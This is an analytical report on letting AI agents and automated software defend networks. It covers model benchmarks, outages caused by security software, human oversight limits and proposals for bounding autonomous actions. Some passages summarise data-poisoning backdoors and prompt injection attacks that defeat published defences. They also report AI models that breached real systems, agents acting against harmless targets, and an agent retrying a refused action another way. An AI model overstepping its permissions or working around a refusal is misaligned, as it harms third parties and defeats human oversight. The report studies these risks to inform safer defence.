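| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with at least one wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% |
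| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets as well. They took a little over four wrong actions for every ten right ones. Depending on the model, they checked trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their actions.

Sonnet made the fewest mistakes but got the lowest score. Barnes's scoring gave a point for a correct action, deducted half a point for a wrong one and did not penalise letting the attack continue. Under this scoring, acting raises the expected score whenever the chance of being correct is above about one-third. Barnes recognises that the total scores hide operational failure. Training an agent on them would also risk teaching it to act too readily.

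Those four models are now out of date. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, some of them newer, on copies of the disks of ten hacked cloud computers. Each model had to work out what had happened and write a plan to fix it. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model found and fixed everything on even one computer. On average, the models met 75% of the detection criteria for malicious items such as programs and accounts, but only 59% of those for the mechanisms that let an intruder return.

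All 23 models did worse at planning repairs than at detection, usually because they made the obvious first fix and omitted the rest. An automated defence that did the same could report success while the intruder still had a way in. The test used frozen disks after the attack, so it does not show how the models would do against an intruder who is still active. The best models released since July would probably score higher.

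### What already runs without approval

Ordinary networks already use many automatic responses, nearly all of them confined to the network itself. Monitoring tools block traffic from addresses they classify as malicious, as Ko (2020) notes in *Cyber Autonomy*, and Rice and colleagues report that playbooks isolate computers or reinstall their software without human involvement. Lee and colleagues' older list of responses suitable for automation includes cutting a connection, restarting a machine and adding a firewall rule. Automation is more restricted in power grids, where, according to Yazdinejad and colleagues, automatic responses are typically limited to the computer network and a person must authorise changes to the relays that protect the physical equipment.

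Systems that choose their own response are much rarer. Rice and colleagues knew of no working network defended by a response policy learned through reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a field study of security teams in which language models mostly assisted analysts rather than making decisions. Vendors want to change this. Barnes cites a count of more than 50 start-ups selling agents for security operations, though the count does not show what customers allow those agents to do.

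Neither vendors' own surveys nor FireEye's count of alerts shows how often software acts without human approval, or how often it acts on the wrong target. A hospital would need both numbers to set a sensible threshold. Vendors are in the best position to supply them, because their products can log every automatic action and every reversal by an analyst. The surveys do cover recovery time. IBM, which sells incident response, found in 2025 that more than 60% of the organisations it surveyed took over 100 days to recover from an incident, according to Gao and colleagues. If that is right, isolating a computer in seconds could limit the damage but would not by itself rebuild the systems already lost.

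## What happens when an automated defence is wrong or deceived?

Security software has caused some of the largest computer outages on record, usually with no attacker involved. A faulty update can crash the machines the software is meant to protect. A detector can mistake something harmless for an attack, or a defence can recognise a real attack and respond badly. These failures need different remedies, and a lower false-positive rate helps only with mistaken detections.

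### Faulty updates

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent Windows computers running its Falcon security software an update that crashed them. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many belonged to large organisations. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals lost access to patient records.

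CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. The update contained patterns for spotting a new kind of attack. Each pattern could check 21 pieces of information about a computer's activity, but the installed software supplied only 20. Earlier patterns had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never tried to read it. A new pattern required a particular value there, and the software read past the end of its list, much as SQLite did in the flaw that Atlantis repaired. Falcon runs partly in the core of Windows, so its failure crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the update because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

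CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection covered this kind of update, which the company designed for speed. In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike promised to release these updates in stages too. If the company had started with 1% of the affected machines and watched them for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The rest would have got the new patterns an hour late, which would have done very little harm because this update was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques.

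Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. Its system for telling bots from people rebuilds a file every few minutes and sends it to the whole network to keep up with new attacks. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, which pushed it past its limit of 200 entries. The software that routes traffic crashed when it read the file, and websites returned errors for about three hours. An older version of that software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people.

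Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack because the failures came and went and the company's status page, hosted elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time. There was no attack, so an automated defence that acted on the same suspicion would have been responding to a false alarm.

### Mistaken detections

On 21 April 2010, McAfee's antivirus software ran as designed, but its new virus definitions wrongly identified svchost.exe, a file that runs many of Windows' basic services, as a virus. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* explains that the software quarantined the file, which made the computer shut down. The error appeared to affect only one version of Windows XP.

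The scale of the McAfee update failure is uncertain. eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach* reports McAfee's figure that 0.5% of its corporate customers were affected, including police forces and hospitals. Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs* repeated an early estimate, whose source is unclear, of 30,000 to 60,000 machines.

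A staged release would have limited this damage too. A vendor can also catch the error by testing new definitions on files it knows to be good. McAfee promised extra checks for updates that affect critical system files. Another option is to forbid the software to quarantine such files without asking. But attackers often disguise malware as system files, so an exemption could help them avoid automatic quarantine.

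False evidence can also come from another automated system. Over about five hours on 20 April 2025, Microsoft's Entra service, which manages logins for many organisations, locked out users because their passwords had supposedly leaked. According to SOCRadar, Microsoft explained that it had mistakenly logged some of the short-lived tokens that keep people signed in. Invalidating those tokens set off the false alerts that led to the lockouts. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* notes that the affected accounts had unique passwords, which made a real leak less likely.

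The alerts came from Microsoft's own mistake, so better knowledge of how intruders behave would not have prevented the lockouts. A cap on automatic lockouts might have helped. If a detector that normally flags ten accounts a week flags a thousand, a broken detector is at least as likely as a thousand thefts, and the software could stop locking accounts until a person has checked the alerts.

### Bad choices of response

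On 30 July 2024 a distributed denial-of-service attack flooded Microsoft's Azure cloud with traffic from many computers at once, activating Azure's automatic defences. But according to Microsoft's statement, reproduced by The Stack, an error in those defences "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it." Some customers had trouble connecting for about eight hours. Help Net Security's *Microsoft* lists several Microsoft 365 administration tools among the services affected.

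The Azure incident is the closest public case to an automated defence detecting an attack correctly and then responding badly, though Microsoft's wording suggests a bug more than a poor decision. The clearest examples come from simulations. In one, a MITRE planner restored a hacked server but left the stolen password working. Real cases may go unrecorded, because a response to a genuine attack looks justified even when a less disruptive one would have worked.

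Google Cloud's suspension of Railway, a company that hosts other developers' software, shows how much damage one response can do. On 19 May 2026 an automated action suspended Railway's account and many others without warning. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) calls the suspension incorrect. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) puts the number of users at 3 million.

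It isn't clear what Google's system was looking for, or whether the action was a security measure. But even a well-founded suspicion would be a weak reason to cut off 3 million people without first calling Railway, which had an account manager at Google. The remedy for a bad response is to make the software try the smallest action that could contain the threat, check whether it worked, and get a person's approval before doing anything that would affect many outsiders.

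### Deceiving a defence

None of these failures required anyone to fool the defence. An attacker who fools it can choose when the mistake happens and whom it hurts, so an error rate measured on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to the risk.

An attacker can trick an automated defence into blocking legitimate users. If a system locks accounts after repeated wrong passwords, anyone who knows a surgeon's username can lock the surgeon out. Similarly, an attacker who can make hostile traffic appear to come from a hospital's laboratory may get the hospital's firewall to block the laboratory. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, and a faster defence does the damage sooner. The hospital could require evidence that is harder to fake before the firewall blocks anything, or keep a list of partners that only a person may block. But if an intruder has taken over a laboratory on that list,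 waiting for a person to block it gives the intruder more time.

An attacker can also corrupt the data a defence learns from. An anomaly detector learns what is normal from recent activity, so an intruder who changes that activity gradually can cause it to treat an attack as normal. In 2009, researchers from Berkeley and Intel tested this on records from an American research network. A simulated attacker who added a moderate amount of misleading traffic beforehand was several times more likely to escape detection.

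Language models learn from far more data, but this protects them less than one might expect. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could install a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. The number needed hardly rose with model size, even though the larger models were trained on more data. The behaviour was only to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and the largest model was small by current standards.

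Language-model agents bring a further problem because they read text that attackers may have written. In a prompt injection attack, an email or log entry contains instructions, which the agent may follow instead of treating as evidence. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Models have improved since then, but the result is a good reason to distrust any defence tested only against attacks its designers already knew.

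The US Army is looking for AI agents that can defend its networks, but in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), Army product manager Wayne Sok warns that vulnerable agents would give adversaries something new to attack. The safest limits on an agent are those that other software enforces. An agent without permission to disconnect a hospital cannot do so, even if an attacker deceives it by email.

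An agent can also go too far without anyone deceiving it. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the breach the most severe case the company has found, and *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes the wider notifications that followed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. None of these incidents involved a deployed network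 defence, but a defensive agent may have similar skills.

### When automated systems react to each other

Two automated defences could provoke each other. Suppose a hospital's software mistakes a burst of traffic from a partner network for an attack and responds, and the partner's software takes the response for an attack. If the hospital answers each unit of hostile activity with *a* units, and the partner answers each of those with *b*, then *n* exchanges multiply the activity by

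(a × b)ⁿ

If *a* and *b* are both 1.5, the activity grows about 3,300-fold over ten exchanges. If the hospital is more restrained and *a* is 0.7, the activity still grows by 5% with each exchange. A mild setting on one side therefore doesn't guarantee that the activity will die down, and neither operator can calculate the product of *a* and *b* without knowing the other's settings.

If both defences act only inside their own networks, the exchange soon ends, because neither can do more than block the other completely. Each side has then lost its connection to a partner. Escalation can go much further if the defences are allowed to act on each other's computers.

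There appears to be no public record of two opposing cyber defences escalating in this way. The argument rests mainly on an analogy with finance. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Regulators found that in 14 seconds high-speed trading programs traded more than 27,000 futures contracts, many of them with one another, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The exchange's automatic five-second pause helped to stop the fall. Paul Scharre uses the crash in *Army of None* to warn of a "flash war". The comparison is useful but limited, because an exchange can pause every trader at once and nobody can pause the whole internet.

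Milder interactions between automated systems have already prolonged outages, even though each program worked reasonably on its own. As Railway recovered, its emptied caches made it send many more requests than usual to GitHub, where its customers keep their code. GitHub limited those requests, which stopped some customers from logging in. At Cloudflare, a backlog of logins and repeated attempts slowed its dashboard again after the first repair. Engineers can reduce the problem by making programs wait longer after each failed attempt, which brings *a* × *b* below 1 in the formula.

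### People err too

People made most of the mistakes described here, including writing the faulty updates that automatic delivery then spread. Having a person approve each action does not always prevent mistakes either, as the Vincennes disaster showed. Doing nothing while an attack spreads also causes harm.

Hospitals provide the best data on that harm. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies. One, by Neprash and colleagues, found that deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38% during downtime caused by cyberattacks. It attributed 69 to 76 deaths between 2016 and 2021 to ransomware, all among patients on Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for older people.

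There is no comparable count of deaths for the CrowdStrike outage, but *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. The study checked from outside whether the hospitals' internet services were responding. Some of the disruptions might have happened anyway, but failures of one type of record-sharing service rose from about six a day to 128. Of the 1,098 disrupted services, 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies.

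By a rough calculation, CrowdStrike's error caused the 759 hospitals about as much downtime as seven successful attacks. The median outage of the record-sharing services was 5.1 hours. If every hospital had lost that much time, the total would be about 3,900 hours, or 161 hospital-days. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* gives an average downtime of more than 24 days after a successful attack on a hospital.

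The comparison is probably too harsh on CrowdStrike because ransomware usually disables more of a hospital than a few crashed services do, though using a median also makes it too lenient by hiding the longest outages. Even so, hospitals would benefit overall if the software prevented more than a handful of such attacks, which seems likely over several years. Ireland's Department of Health, whose new security software blocked the ransomware in 2021, would have been worse off if it had waited for a perfect product.

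The stronger objection to automated defence is that its errors can happen everywhere at once. If analysts at 1,000 hospitals each wrongly disconnect their own hospital one day in 1,000, then on average one hospital is offline each day, and its neighbours can take its patients. If the hospitals all use the same software and it wrongly disconnects all of them on the same one day in 1,000, the average is unchanged, but on that day no neighbouring hospital is online to take patients.

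The data suggest that when a cyberattack disrupts some hospitals, others nearby take some of their patients. During the WannaCry attack in 2017, infected English hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, but *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found no significant change in total activity across all hospital trusts. Straw and colleagues also cite evidence that ransomware attacks send more patients to nearby hospitals and lengthen waits there. Hospitals would be less likely to fail at the same time if they used different products or updated them at different times.

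### What can be undone

A vendor can often withdraw a bad file or order quickly, but restoring the service takes much longer.

| Failure | Time to withdraw the bad file or order | Time to restore service |
|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2010 | Less than a day | Repair tool released two days later |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | About 99% of machines back after ten days |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | About 3 hours | Most traffic minutes later, everything after about 5.6 hours |
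| Railway, 2026 | Less than 20 minutes | About 8 hours |

McAfee's faulty update disabled what companies needed to repair it. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that companies could not remove the bad definitions with the tool they had used to distribute them, because the affected computers had lost their network connection. Staff had to carry McAfee's repair tool to each machine. BetaNews' *One very false positive* points out that USB sticks were a problem too, because Windows needed the quarantined file to read them. CrowdStrike's customers also had to repair computers by hand. An automated defence should therefore have a recovery method that doesn't depend on anything the defence might disable.

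Railway got its account back within minutes, but lifting the suspension did not undo the failures it had already caused. Railway's disks, computers and network connections each had to be restored separately. Customers whose software ran on other companies' machines also lost service, because Railway stored its directions for reaching those machines at Google. Khanduri and De Arkland accept responsibility for that design.

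The Army wants an "undo" function for its agents' commands and a master switch that stops pending actions within seconds. Both would help with a wrongly suspended account, as long as somebody notices the mistake. They would help much less if the agent had cut off a hospital's scanners. A delay of minutes to hours can be decisive for patients with strokes, cardiac arrest or major trauma, the groups Straw and colleagues single out.

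## What can a human supervisor still do at machine speed?

Human supervisors can seldom approve a response that has to happen within seconds. They can still decide beforehand what the defence software may do, stop it when it goes wrong and reverse some of its mistakes. They can also approve less urgent actions individually. A software repair can often wait hours for approval, but an infected computer sometimes has to be disconnected from the network within a minute.

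### How much time each action leaves

Attackers often exploit a vulnerability before a patch exists, and reviewing patches faster would not remove that head start. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting vulnerabilities, on average, seven days before a patch existed. A two-hour review of the patch would lengthen that week of exposure by about 1%.

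CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that attackers start scanning for a flaw within minutes of its public announcement. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies signed in June, urges organisations to patch faster for this reason. But the owner of a vulnerable program can usually block access to it while somebody reviews the patch, so the need for speed justifies shortening that review but not abolishing it.

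Waiting for human approval is more dangerous when an intruder is already inside. In CrowdStrike's figures, criminals took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine. Kutscher reports that when one criminal group breaks in and passes its access to another, the median time to the hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the 2025 investigations. The second group also doesn't necessarily do any damage within those 22 seconds. The first group now often installs the second group's tools as it breaks in, so the figure partly measures how well criminals prepare.

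A supervisor must act after a usable alarm and before serious harm. Staff at Ireland's health service had six weeks after the antivirus alarm, but hardly any time once the encryption began. In Mandiant's cases, intruders stayed for a median of 14 days before detection, and 122 days for espionage. Two minutes spent on approval is trivial by comparison, but these figures don't measure the time between alarm and harm.

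An attack also moves more slowly when humans have to take part in it. Britain's NCSC forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled attackers would have to remain involved. The breaches by AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 make that forecast a weak basis for planning.

A flood of traffic can be over before anyone has read the alarm. In May 2025 Cloudflare blocked one that peaked at 7.3 terabits per second and lasted 45 seconds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists such floods, bursts of password guessing and a computer sending data out among the events that move too fast for software to consult a person. But a fixed filter can stop many floods, and a website unreachable for 45 seconds has usually suffered no lasting harm. An intruder might use the same 45 seconds to steal a password that works for months. The strongest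 case for acting without approval is therefore containing an intruder, especially when the action causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, such as isolating one office computer.

The case for acting at machine speed is weakest when the target is a server outside the network. A hospital can immediately block the server's address at its own firewall, then take the time to find out who rents the machine. If thieves are copying patient records to the server, wiping it within minutes could stop the records spreading, but this is justified only if the thieves have no other copy and the server holds nothing that matters to anyone else. Faster software would not make either fact easier to establish.

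### What approval catches and misses

Even with time to think, people approve many actions they should refuse. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an AI agent that sometimes tried to go beyond its task. Those who had to approve each action let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. Trained analysts might refuse more, though they would also work under more pressure.

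One cause of such mistakes is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it leads people both to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to follow its bad advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both effects in 1999, with 80 students doing a simulated flying task. When an automated aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

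The bias varies from person to person. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with and without advice. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) applies a similar test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and to the general public. Each participant classifies ten aircraft, and in most cases then sees a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and may change the answer. Recording the first answer shows whether the advice helped or misled the participant, and a security team could use the same method.

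Attention also fades during long monitoring tasks. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) still treats this decline as well established for most people. But *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) points out that many laboratory tasks are dull and undemanding, so the results may not carry over to a busy office. A security team's night shift can include both long dull periods and short, very busy ones.

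The evidence on alert fatigue is less clear than its reputation suggests. *Cry Wolf* (2020) introduced a platform for testing analysts on simulated alarms, such as one user logging in from two distant cities within an hour. In 2023 its developers, Lucas Layman and William Roden, reported an experiment comparing people whose alarms were 50% false with people whose alarms were 86% false. The second group was 40% slower and its precision, the share of alarms judged real that were real, was 47% lower, but it was not significantly worse at recognising real attacks.

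The higher share of false alarms could by itself explain most of the fall in precision. Suppose analysts always recognise 80% of real alarms and wrongly confirm 20% of false ones. Their precision is 80% when half of all alarms are false, but 39% when 86% are false, although their skill hasn't changed. The slowdown is more worrying than the fall in precision for a team that is already short of time.

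Outside the laboratory, people often respond to too many requests by approving them all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. These counts do not give a failure rate, because few people report an approval that worked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. One person interviewed for that study refused several requests, but the agent then tried another way of doing the same thing.

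A similar problem arises when analysts work with AI advice. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a trial of an assistant called CyberAlly, in which analysts checked all of its suggestions at first and later intervened only when they thought it necessary. That could be well-earned trust or the start of complacency, and an observer could not tell which from the analysts' behaviour. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI companion in a working security team, acknowledges that the companion's reasoning influenced the analysts, so they could not independently judge its accuracy. It suggests hiring other analysts to redo some of the cases.

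Better design can help. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's, and that managers slip known errors into the queue to see who catches them. An operator who never overrules a system known to make errors is not really reviewing it. *ContextBuddy* (2025) instead shows analysts the evidence for and against each explanation of an alarm, without recommending one. Both methods make people think harder but probably slow each decision.

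*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions where security is critical.

### Ten analysts and 300 requests

Suppose the hospital's software proposes 300 actions an hour, and an analyst needs two minutes to check each one. The work takes

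300 × 2 = 600 minutes

which fully occupies ten analysts, with no breaks and no time to investigate anything. Keeping ten seats filled day and night takes 48 people working 35 hours a week, before holidays and illness. A single analyst would have 12 seconds per action, and would probably approve nearly everything.

Attacks also come in bursts. If the 300 requests arrive within ten minutes, ten analysts need an hour to clear them, and the last request waits about 50 minutes. By then the average intruder in CrowdStrike's figures would have reached another machine.

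The hospital could instead let the software act at once and have five analysts spend ten minutes each on 30 of the 300 actions. They would miss most isolated mistakes, because they would see only a tenth of the actions. But software tends to repeat its mistakes. If a faulty rule locked out 20 people in that hour, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Ghanem predicts that when there are very many actions, checking a sample of them catches more errors than approving each one, but he presents this as a hypothesis for others to test. Sampling also depends on being able to undo the software's actions, because analysts find a mistake after it has affected somebody.

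### Limits based on reversibility

Ghanem's "action envelope" is a set of actions that an accountable person has authorised the software to take at speed, with bounds on each. The main requirement for including an action is that the organisation can reverse it within a time it can tolerate. The software must wait for approval before taking any other action, and is not allowed to take one that is too urgent to wait.

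Ghanem also makes the software's freedom depend on how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly someone must act, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the evidence.

| Most freedom allowed | Examples |
|---|---|
| Software acts alone | Sorting and ranking alarms |
| Software acts within set limits, and a supervisor can stop it | Blocking an address for a fixed period; isolating a working computer, if staff have tested automatic restoration |
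| A person approves each action | Isolating a working computer that has no automatic restoration; testing an attack on a live system |
| Software only advises | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system, where an attacker may have shaped what counts as normal |
| People always decide | Changing the limits; retraining the detector; switching off a safeguard |

This sensible division settles many disputes because it applies to individual actions instead of whole products. For example, a hospital can allow a product to block an address for an hour but forbid it to change the firewall's permanent rules.

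The weak point is the word "reversible", because reversing an action does not undo the disruption it has already caused. Ghanem's detailed rule is also looser than his definition. It lets software act without approval when time is short and the action is either reversible or independently checkable, so an irreversible action could qualify. He leaves the thresholds to each organisation and reports no new experiment. Systems that control physical equipment make up much of what a hospital or power company wants to protect, and Ghanem says they need separate treatment because people often can't undo their effects.

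### An idea from self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars define the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as dry motorways in daylight. Engineers call this the operational design domain. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt it to cyber defence with a domain that has four parts:

domain ⊆ assets × times × data × responses

An organisation lists the combinations it allows. In Kang and colleagues' example, software may isolate a test computer during normal supervised operation, but it needs two people's approval to act on services that customers use, and it may never reset every password in an organisation. A rule can allow more combinations in an emergency, for instance when there are strong signs of ransomware and the software has recently passed an integrity check.

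The proposal also gives the software four operating states. It can only advise, take reversible actions, take high-impact actions that somebody has authorised beforehand, or stop. For each state, the organisation estimates the probability that a qualified person could override the software in time:

P = Pr(qualified override within the time limit)

This lets an auditor check the claim that a human supervises the system. If staff manage to override the software within a minute in 85 of 100 daytime drills, P is 0.85. If they manage it in only 30 of 100 night drills, the hospital has much less supervision at night, regardless of its policy. P measures only whether a person could step in, not whether they would make the right decision.

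After an incident, the organisation's responsibility rises if the software acted outside its domain, if P was low, or if the organisation failed any of seven conditions. These conditions, which Kang and colleagues call a "safe harbor", include keeping records that nobody can secretly alter, rehearsing how to undo actions and having outsiders test the system. Meeting them provides evidence that the organisation took care, but doesn't give it legal immunity.

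With equal weights of 1, the formula is

responsibility = outside domain + (1 − P) + conditions failed

The first and last terms are 0 or 1. If the organisation met the conditions, an action with P at 0.85 scores 0.15 inside the domain and 1.15 outside it. Kang and colleagues intend the score to guide an investigation and do not use it to calculate damages.

The paper applies the scheme to two invented incidents. In one, software mistakes an approved transfer of many files for ransomware and cuts off a server. In the other, a clock error during maintenance makes ordinary logins fail, and the software locks out everyone. The exercise is useful because both mistakes are plausible, but it shows only that the scheme can assign blame after an invented event. In the file-transfer case, the software broke its limits because nobody had told it about the transfer. A limit that depends on the maintenance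 calendar can fail whenever the calendar is wrong or incomplete.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with cars fails in several ways. A car crash happens in one place, whereas a bad security action can spread through many companies' systems. An attacker may also target the safeguards themselves or exploit the limits on what the software may do. If the software can advise but not act during maintenance, an intruder who learns the schedule will attack then, whereas the timing of rain does not depend on when a car is vulnerable. The example domain would also exclude a lot of ordinary hospital work, because it requires explicit permission in advance for anything involving sensitive personal data.

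### The Balsillie paper's four principles

Yazdinejad and colleagues, writing for the Balsillie Papers series, start from infrastructure that has to react before anyone can authorise it. They propose four principles:

1. Policy rules limit what software may do. The rules list permitted actions, equipment it must never alter, a time limit for each action and a safe state to fall back on.
2. Software refers a case to people when it crosses a threshold.
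3. Outsiders can check its decisions afterwards, using protected records that connect each event to the resulting action.
4. Operators warn their neighbours and agree procedures with them when automatic actions could affect networks across a border.

For the second principle, they suggest a simple rule. The software must refer the case and restrict itself if it has been acting for too long, if its confidence is too low, or if the risk or the effect on outsiders is too high. Including the effect on outsiders is the rule's best feature, because a defender acting alone has little reason to count harm to other people.

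It is also the hardest part to carry out. The hospital can't set a limit on harm to the rented server's other customers if it doesn't know who they are. Referring a case to a person also does not give that person time to decide. If a substation needs an answer within milliseconds, the software will in practice restrict itself and wait, so the choice of safe state matters more than the person on call. An attacker might provoke referrals to keep the defence in its restricted state. Yazdinejad and colleagues illustrate the principles with a simplified power grid but do not test them on a real one.

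### Writing good limits is hard

All three proposals assume that people can write good limits, but there is some experimental evidence that they often can't. In the study of overreaching agents, an initial sample of 94 people included 16 who wrote their rules in advance. They blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action, though with such a small group the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. They were also writing rules for an AI assistant rather than for cyber defence. A security team can do better by running a draft rule against last year's alarms to see whom it would have locked out.

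Limits on single actions can also fail to prevent harm from many permitted actions combined. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is named after this problem. A hospital might let software isolate any one computer on a ward. If the software isolates 400 of them in ten minutes, it closes the hospital without breaking a rule. The limits therefore need to cover the combined effect, for example by allowing the software to isolate at most five computers an hour and never the last working one on a ward.

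### The US Army's experiment

The US Army offers the most detailed public example of an organisation deciding how much freedom to give defensive software. On 27 April 2026 it brought executives from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike, to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise. U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes the scenario as a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary used AI to launch continuous attacks that adapted faster than human defenders could respond.

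According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, the exercise was a seminar in which each executive made suggestions and officers asked questions. It therefore produced opinions about machine-speed defence but no measurements. Several of the participating companies sell the tools under discussion.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, came away with 19 points to consider, none of which was a product. The biggest was that the Army had to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents, which he called a "risk acceptance continuum". Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation, with more risk accepted during a conflict than in peacetime. Eubank also told reporters that AI had to do more than assist people, or the Army would fall further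 behind, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*.

A sliding scale makes sense if a successful attack would do more damage in wartime, because weaker evidence then justifies the same response. But an enemy also has more reason to deceive the software in wartime, so the evidence may be less reliable just when the Army lowers its standard. The Patriot crews of 2003 were using settings designed for a mass missile attack while the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

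Project Griffin, a pilot that the Army opened to companies in August, would build such a scale into software. Drew Lawrence reported in DefenseScoop that administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the "confidence thresholds" for different levels of response. For example, they might let the software block an address at 60% confidence in peacetime and 30% in wartime, but require a person's approval to shut down a server. The Army also wants an automatic record of every action, along with the stop switch and undo function.

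The stop switch covers only pending actions at the higher levels, so it would not reverse any that the software had already taken. If the software takes five actions a second and a supervisor needs a minute to notice a mistake, the software will have taken 300 actions by then. A cap of 20 actions would stop it after four seconds, leaving the undo function 20 actions to reverse instead of 300.

An officer who lowers one of the adjustable thresholds may in effect be approving hundreds of later actions. That change deserves at least as much scrutiny as a single approval, and should probably require a second signature and expire after a set time.

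Army Cyber Command has been building its own agents. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that Task Force Lexington trains the agents in an isolated test environment before they work on the Army's part of the Pentagon network. The command plans to loosen their restrictions gradually, and Eubank said that none had yet strayed. The Army received more than 100 proposals for Project Griffin and narrowed the field to ten companies, then to two.

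In October 2026 Eubank said that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop." *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, and that teams of agents check in with human teams every day. This careful approach is reassuring, but Eubank's phrase does not establish that a person approves each action. Some of the work may be closer to "on the loop", since a daily check-in does not amount to approving every action.

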